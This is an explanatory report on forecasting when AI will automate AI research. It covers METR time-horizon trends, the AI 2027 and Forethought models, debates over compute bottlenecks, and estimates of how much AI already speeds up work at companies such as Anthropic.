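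Even within one set of tasks, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, so a trend line that begins in 2024 probably includes some of the easier progress, which is a reason to suspect it is a little too steep.

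### Tidy tasks and real work

Nearly all of METR's horizon tasks have answers that a program can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, since the check supplies the reward. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked quickly.

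For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so the first result counts against the early arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. It matters less for an Automated Coder, which only has to do the engineering.

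Results are similar for ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that scored highest on its combined index of benchmarks.

OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on research tasks of two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours on that work, about a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the rules for success differ. If the factor of ten is right and stays constant, agents will reach each horizon on real work 12 months after they reach it on the benchmark.

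Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a larger gap. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant gap of that size would delay the date by about a year and a half. The benchmark horizons are themselves estimates, which Naam converts from Epoch AI's index. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons other than difficulty. If a fifth of requests are impossible as written, say because the agent lacks access to a file, no model can exceed 80% at any task length.

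Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, would matter much more. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If the gap is widening, real work has a longer doubling time than METR's tasks, and the forecaster has the wrong value for the most important input. Four months at one company is too short to establish this, but it would be the first thing to check when more data comes out.

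### Choosing the target

No company has an Automated Coder, so nobody can measure the time horizon of one. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess the equivalent figure for *AI 2027*'s timeline model, which used a more demanding milestone called a "superhuman coder". To reach it, a company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

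Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the target by a factor of about 80. Jurkovic put the required 80% horizon at a month and a half, and Lifland put it at ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on a company's real tasks if the best engineers set the human times, but that METR's tidier tasks and slower human timings called for a much higher figure. Raising the target is one way to allow for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland's 80% range for the target ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is almost 14 doublings, so uncertainty about the target can move the estimated date by about four years at the current pace.

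The current and target horizons in the formula must use the same success rate. As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's target for an Automated Coder was an 80% horizon of one year, whereas the 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still what it was for GPT-5, the current 80% horizon is only about five hours. One work-year is then 8.7 doublings, or 31 months, away, which moves the date from autumn 2028 to mid-2029.

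### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

The first of *AI 2027*'s two methods, time-horizon extension, is a more elaborate version of the formula above. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. A simulation repeated the calculation many times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges, to produce a distribution of dates. The method also added a median of four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted a little because companies may have better models than they release.

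With a constant doubling time, Lifland's target of ten work-years is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes, which would have taken 73 months and put the superhuman coder in spring 2031. But Lifland gave only a 45% probability to constant doubling. Another 45% went to a faster-than-exponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a curve that slows down in the same way. On the faster curve, n doublings take

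T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months in total, where T is the length of the first one. The same 16.3 doublings then take only 37 months, which would bring the date forward to spring 2028. The published median was earlier still, 2027, partly because the simulation also let AI speed up its own development along the way.

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which human experts had also been scored. Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend in models' scores and expected it to reach the level of the best human in about 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

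| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Company-specific skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians, in months, add up to roughly 43 for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for the professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. The method's median arrival dates for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasts differ most on working without ready-made tests, for which there was little data. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that they estimated most of the gaps much less rigorously than the first. The method's advantage is that it makes the difference between a benchmark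 and a job explicit.

### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

In 2025 a computational physicist examined the model's code and published a long technical critique, mainly of its faster-than-exponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, so it passes any target by then, regardless of where it started. A Reddit user demonstrated this by lowering the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

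The critic also objected that the simulation treated both the 10% and the 15-minute starting point as certain, although the 10% was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. The critic doubted this for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. The doubling time had been shorter since 2024, but a single speed-up could also mean that growth had moved to a faster constant rate. Even if growth is accelerating, it could follow many curves other than the one in the model.

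A better argument for the general shape is that an AI that can do any job a person can, however long, has no finite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. But like I. J. Good's argument, this one does not establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Past data won't settle this either, since *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible curves to METR's results and found that all four matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

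How much the shape matters depends on the distance to the target. Starting from 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the waits in months are:

| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| One work-year | 22 | 17 | 29 |
| Ten work-years | 34 | 23 | 53 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the nearest target, but for the farthest, the longest of the three waits is more than twice the shortest. The critique therefore weakened the 2025 forecast, which had to cover 16 doublings, more than it would weaken a forecast made now with a target of one work-year.

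Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, disagreed with the critic on method, and accepted some of the specific points. For example, he agreed to remove the argument that shrinking delays between training a model and releasing it were a sign of accelerating growth. Shrinking delays make public progress look faster than the underlying progress, so they are evidence against acceleration. A revised model, which appeared while the critic was still writing, no longer treated the 10% as certain. Its medians were two years later than before, 2029 by the first method and 2030 by the second, and the upper ends of its 80% ranges were 2052 and 2095. The critic thought that most of the objections still applied. In the AI 2027 team's next model, changing only the setting that controls this acceleration can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028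 to 2050.

In April 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team cited new data from METR and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. By the formula, lowering the horizon accounts for only about six months of the shift in his median.

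By November the team expected even the later milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The main reason was METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic, which their model had not predicted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also extended two other trends without assuming any further acceleration. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research gave a date of late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. Both trends are weaker evidence than time horizons because they rely on people's judgments of their own work. Lifland and colleagues also warn that the reported gains may be too high.

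## Estimating a date when the system speeds up its own development

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. That assumption weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because each better system helps build the next one sooner. Meanwhile, the easy improvements run out, and each further gain takes more work. To allow for both effects, a forecaster needs a model of how research effort turns into better AI.

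### Dividing human time by the speed-up

In the simplest model, the forecaster estimates how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help, then divides by how many times faster AI makes the work. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses this method for the later stages of the *AI 2027* scenario, assuming that the computing power used for training stays fixed. Its speed-up covers only software progress, so it is larger than the speed-up of AI progress as a whole.

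One of their steps starts from a Superhuman AI Researcher, which they define strictly. It matches the best human researcher, works 30 times faster and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. The step ends with a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would need 19 years for this step and that AI would speed it up 25-fold:

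19 years ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months

However, the 80% range for the human-only time runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Dividing both ends by the speed-up of 25 gives a range from one month to 15 years. If the true figure were at the upper end, the nine-month estimate would be too short by a factor of 20, even if the speed-up were exactly right.

A constant speed-up is too cautious, since the AI also improves during the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the speed-up rises exponentially from 25 to 250 along the way. If people would need T years, and the speed-up rises in this way from m₀ to m₁, the calendar time is

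T × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

For 19 years, the formula gives 0.3 years, which matches the forecast's published median. It also matches the lower end of the forecast's simulated range, 0.04 years. For the upper end, it gives about 6 years, but the forecast lists 56. The 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6, because the 80% range for this milestone ends in 2034 in the forecast's table of dates.

The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns, with AI's research ability rising by a fixed amount each time the total effort spent on it doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes about 10 years of effort to match the company's median researcher and 5 more to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher, so total effort grows by half. The next step is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the first step took 10 years instead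 of 5, the second would take 60 instead of 19, so a small uncertainty about the first milestone becomes a very large one about the next.

The 25-fold speed-up is also a judgment. Multiplying guesses about separate benefits, such as smaller experiments and fewer bugs, gave a 417-fold speed-up, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. A second method started from researchers who think 30 times faster but have a thirtieth of the computing power per working hour, and gave 26. A third used a survey of five current or former staff of AI companies and gave 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on the last two partly because they agree closely. But that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, which comes from asking eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

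A common objection to such large speed-ups is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the amount of work isn't fixed, because an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. This argument is sound for an AI with excellent judgment, but it applies little to one that only codes. They accept that the other steps in research would limit progress with a coding-only AI, and estimate that coding 100 times faster would speed up software research only about fivefold.

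The formula for a rising speed-up also works for the wait before the first milestone. Extending METR's trend to a horizon of one work-year gave a wait of 22 months. If AI's growing help gradually raises the pace to twice today's by the milestone, the wait falls to 16 months. It falls to 11 months if the pace reaches five times today's, and to 9 months if it reaches ten times. Even strong feedback before the milestone therefore changes this estimate by less than a factor of three, provided that the supply of researchers and chips keeps growing as before. Only the increase over today's pace counts, because the trend already includes the help that AI gives now. Dividing the 22 months by AI's full speed-up would count that help twice.

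### Labour, computing power and diminishing returns

Dividing by a speed-up leaves open where the speed-up comes from. Economists approach this with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. In AI research the main inputs are labour L, from people or AI, and computing power C for experiments. The most common formula is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research input = L^α × C^(1−α)

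Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. More labour always increases research input, but less than proportionally. With an α of 0.5, for example, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research input.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies this function to a company that has replaced each researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The faster thinking multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The extra copies help less because they partly duplicate each other's work, so Forethought lowers their exponent to 0.3, which gives a factor of 2.8. In total, 900 times the labour makes software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Forethought chose a lower median of 8 for this initial speed-up, with a range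 from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

After the initial jump, the AI's own progress changes the pace. Let S be the level of software, measured so that doubling S is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. In Forethought's model, the growth rate of S is proportional to

S^(p(1 − 1/r))

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, and each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and if r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. The other parameter, p, measures how strongly the pace responds to extra AI labour at any given moment.

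Some simplified accounts omit p and make the growth rate proportional to S^(1−1/r). That holds only if p is 1, meaning that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of progress. Forethought's median for p is 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6, because AI copies duplicate one another's work and experiments need computing power. The table shows the time for ten doublings of software (roughly a thousandfold improvement) as a multiple of the time for the first.

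| r | If p = 1 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (Forethought's upper bound) | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 1.2 (its median) | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.4 (its lower bound) | 18,000 | 59 |

When p is 1, the total time depends almost entirely on r, but when p is 0.3, moving r across Forethought's whole range changes the total time only about tenfold. A low p weakens the feedback in both directions, so it rules out both the most explosive growth and the near-total standstill.

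The initial speed-up then matters at least as much as r. Forethought assumes that software, on this measure, has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. At an r of 1.2, ten doublings take a little over three months with that speed-up, 13 months with a twofold speed-up, and about three and a half weeks with a 32-fold one. Ten doublings take 16 days with the most favourable values of both r and the speed-up, and more than seven years with the least favourable.

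These figures hold r constant, but in the full model r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at an assumed limit on how good software can get. Forethought guesses that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. With the median values, progress accelerates for a while and then slows down. Over many simulations, the model gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress at least ten. The model assumes that nobody pauses the work to check it.

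### Whether the loop sustains itself

Whether progress accelerates at all after the initial jump depends on whether r is above 1, and the evidence for that is thin. Forethought started from an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then adjusted this figure five times:

- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models;
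- up to 4, for improvements made after the main training run;
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments no longer grows;
- down to 1.7, because researchers no longer get larger hardware on which new kinds of algorithm start to work;
- down to 1.2, for the easy gains that will be gone by 2030.

Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the model's 60% chance of initial acceleration mostly reflects Forethought's judgment on these five points.

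Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite more recent estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. They note that the data are limited and the result depends on simplifying assumptions.

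*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition. It depends on how much the rate of new improvements rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with the number of people and chips held fixed. Past discoveries affect this rate directly by making the next one easier or, more often, harder to find. They also affect it through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which find further improvements faster. If the two effects add up to more than 1%, progress accelerates without any additional people or chips. The total can be less than 1% even when the loop is fully automated, so automation alone doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

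Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close the industry is to this threshold. They measured capability with Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks and found that, to reach the threshold, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents came into use, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. That figure has risen recently, and it is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. If the estimate is about right, the loop does not yet sustain itself, and today's acceleration still depends on growing numbers of chips and researchers. In that case, feedback at its present strength would not make up the difference if chip supplies leveled off.

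### Modelling the years before full automation

Forethought's main model starts once AI has fully automated AI research, so it can't estimate when that will happen. Two other models also cover the period before then, when AI does a growing share of the work.

The simpler one, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, dates from February 2026 and has eight parameters. People work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI can do a fraction f of all tasks, the same human workforce spread over the remaining ones amounts to L/(1 − f). When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% each gets a hundred times as many. Software efficiency S then grows at the rate

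(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where ζ measures how much computing power matters, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. The fraction f depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. It follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never gets there.

Labour has only a small effect in this formula. In the middle of METR's ranges α is about 0.2, so even the hundredfold concentration of human effort at 99% automation raises research output only about 2.6-fold. METR found that growth in computing power raises research output more than growth in labour does. It assumes that computing power will rise 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Its median date for 99% automation, 2032, therefore depends on this growth in computing power, and a forecaster who used it to predict software-only improvement would expect automation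 too soon.

The uncertainty in that date comes mainly from β and from how quickly better AI leads to more automated tasks. METR, which describes its parameter values as educated guesses, assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the model's S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 99% then takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year in the model, through a fivefold annual gain in software efficiency combined with growth in computing power. If that rate stayed constant, an AI industry that was half automated in January 2026 would reach 99% between autumn 2028 and mid-2033. The dates span only about five years, although the compute estimates span more than five orders of magnitude, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the compute required. Errors in the target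 horizon have a limited effect on a trend for the same reason.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the larger model, the AI Futures Model, which the *AI 2027* team built to replace its earlier ones. METR counts 33 parameters in it. The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and it treats coding and "research taste" as separate skills. Research taste is the ability to choose promising experiments and learn the right lessons from them. Once AI has automated coding, writing code even faster brings little benefit because a shortage of chips delays the experiments, and further progress depends mainly on research taste.

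The loop then sustains itself only if the AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get scarce. In the median case it improves too slowly, so with better taste alone and no growth in computing power, each doubling of the software speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In the team's earlier takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Five doublings together would take 7.4 times as long as the first alone in the newer model, and 2.8 times as long in the older one. The newer model still produced self-sustaining acceleration from taste alone in 38% of its simulations.

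The team also corrected how it modeled AI speeding up AI research before full automation. An implicit assumption in the earlier timelines model was that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which ignores diminishing returns. Fixing this, and lowering the estimate of how much AI systems help before they can do everything, moved the median date for full coding automation about two years later. Counting computing power for experiments as an input added about another year.

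METR built its simpler model partly because the date of an Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's model leaves out time horizons, research taste and complete automation, but still gives a date in the early 2030s for 99% automation, close to the date the larger model gave at the time for full coding automation. This agreement is some evidence that the details matter less than one might fear. But METR based its model on the AI Futures Model and took many of its values from existing forecasts, so both models would share any mistakes in those sources.

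Both models use effective compute to determine which tasks AI can do, so they treat a cheaper system as equivalent to a more capable one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two. Greater efficiency lets the same chips supply more AI labour, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In this model the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. A company that can run ten times as many AI coders gains little if they have to wait for a person to choose the next experiment. Falling costs, which are the easiest kind of software progress to measure, may therefore be a poor guide to how much faster research will go.

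### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

A Cobb-Douglas function has the strange implication that, with enough labour, research can go arbitrarily fast on a single chip. Sceptics think forecasts of a software-only explosion depend on this assumption. Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that researchers have to learn from experiments, so faster thinking helps only until they run short of computing power to test their ideas.

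A more flexible formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, makes it possible to state the disagreement precisely:

output = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter a sets the weight of computing power, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and if computing power is fixed, adding labour can speed up research only to a certain limit. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour increases and computing power stays the same, with a = 0.5.

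| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no maximum |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Erdil and Barnett cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They conclude that at this value a software-only loop would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the table, this elasticity limits the pace of research to about six times today's. Research at that pace could still improve efficiency more than tenfold if it went on for long enough, so their conclusion also requires diminishing returns to set in quickly.

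Erdil and Barnett give two other reasons to doubt a software-only explosion. Of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, at three- to fourfold a year each, which suggests that software progress depends on computing power. Better programming tools have also automated much of the coding in research over several decades without causing an explosion of discoveries. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is of low quality, and they treat a software-only explosion as unlikely by default but don't rule it out.

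Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the comparison with manufacturing. Economists typically estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but in a software intelligence explosion it would change by many orders of magnitude. Their data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. A company with abundant AI labour could also reorganize its research around methods that need fewer chips, and elasticity estimates over longer periods, which allow for such changes, tend to be higher.

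More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is the best evidence on Forethought's side, and it makes it hard to believe that near-frontier experiments are all that matters. They could still be a partial limit, since the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same decade.

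*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a related argument by imagining AI companies with their present staff but only an abacus for computing. Applied to these companies, the same kind of formula would imply that modern chips could speed up AI progress no more than about fourfold, which is absurd. The formula treats whatever mix of labour and chips it starts from as balanced. But computing power for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and labour by three or four, so today's mix is not special. The maximum speeds in the table are therefore much less certain than they look.

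Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix of computing power and labour changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute for each other. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate from the same data fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

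Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software-only explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, even without extra researchers, which they consider fairly implausible. If it is above 1, the condition is much weaker and may well hold. Their data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. They had only 27 yearly observations and no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so that estimate in particular deserves little weight.

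Chan and colleagues consider it an open question how much very small experiments reveal about what works in the largest models. They may reveal little, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it. Internal data from AI companies on how large an experiment has to be would help more than another estimate from manufacturing.

Even people who use the Cobb-Douglas function disagree about how much computing power matters. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies, whose work needs more chips. Forethought's median parameters imply 50%, while the middle of METR's ranges implies only about 20%. In METR's model, additional chips therefore speed up research much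 more than in the others, and additional AI labour much less.

Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case scarce computing power would slow the loop only in its later stages. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. It also suggests that the exact value of ρ within its range matters little until AI labour is several orders of magnitude larger than human labour. The table partly supports this. With 1,000 times the labour, the results at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of three, which is tolerable only in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

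The dispute matters much less for when the first self-bootstrapping system arrives than for what happens afterwards. With ten times the research labour, the elasticities in the table give speed-ups between 2.4 and 3.2, and the range is even narrower with less labour. Until that system arrives, it matters more whether the supply of chips keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow because larger computing projects take longer to complete, which could leave companies short of chips for experiments. A forecast like METR's, which relies on growing computing power, would then be too early even if its treatment of the feedback were correct.

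### Delays that more labour can't shorten

Some steps take time however much labour and computing power a company has. The most important is training, which can take three months or more for a leading model. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how far that can go. Forethought tested a version of its forecasting model in which the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up, and the chance of compressing three years of progress into one hardly changed. That result assumes that the company can always use efficiency gains to shorten training.

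Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out what happens if they can't. His model's reproduction number compares how much each gain in AI's research ability boosts later research with how much harder the remaining problems have become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The effect of a gain can't multiply by more than this number per cycle, however fast the research itself becomes. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a three-month cycle, the effect takes at least five months to double and 17 months to grow tenfold. A forecast in which progress becomes ten times faster within weeks needs a much higher reproduction number or a much shorter cycle.

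In Burtsev's model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so AI can improve very quickly while the number is still below 1. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone notices, because the extra growth is small at first and looks like ordinary acceleration. A steeper benchmark trend is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to drive its own progress. A forecaster who responds to it by switching to a runaway curve may be extrapolating a temporary increase in spending.

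## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI development

Any model with feedback needs a starting value for how much AI accelerates research today. Nobody can observe this directly, because that would require comparing an AI company with the same company working without AI. Researchers instead infer it from what staff report, how much code they write, how many tasks agents finish and how fast AI models improve. Published estimates range from a slowdown to a 12-fold gain, in large part because some describe researcher uplift and others describe research speed-up.

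### Asking the staff

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. Seven months earlier, the research teams had guessed a fourfold speedup. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR treated the October result as very loose evidence.

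People who give such a number have rarely worked out what it implies. Ryan Greenblatt does so for the fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the figure were right, Anthropic would be just as happy for its technical staff to lose all their AI tools but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

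In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which issues (bugs to fix or features to add) a group of open-source developers could use AI on. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, partly attributes the slowdown to inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem at Anthropic. Models have also improved enormously since, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects developers' speed now. It is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of that effect.

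Later estimates are higher, but they are also self-reported. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gain in speed is larger because people use AI for some tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. They therefore recalled a clear benefit from about the time when the trial found none, although the survey covered different people and asked a different question. METR removed only 3% of respondents for inconsistent answers, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than the other respondents.

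Survey design also matters. METR criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no".

### Counting code

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa calculated how large the gain would be if the new code were as good as the old.

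Research output in this calculation is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else a researcher produces. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, both exponents are 0.5. Assuming that AI helps only with code, the researcher uplift is

8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

To get from there to a research speed-up, Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, the speed-up is

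2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

By the same formula, a twofold speed-up would require an uplift of 3.5.

The obvious worry is that code and other work may be poor substitutes, in which case piles of extra code would add little. Surprisingly, this hardly changes the result. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for output still to rise eightfold. The time it frees then goes into the other work. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers will spend most of their day on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same output. Solving Kwa's model for three elasticities of substitution gives:

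| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The share of time spent coding before AI matters more. Kwa assumed it was half for simplicity, but acknowledged substantial uncertainty. A share of 30% would lower the uplift to 1.9, and 70% would raise it to 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

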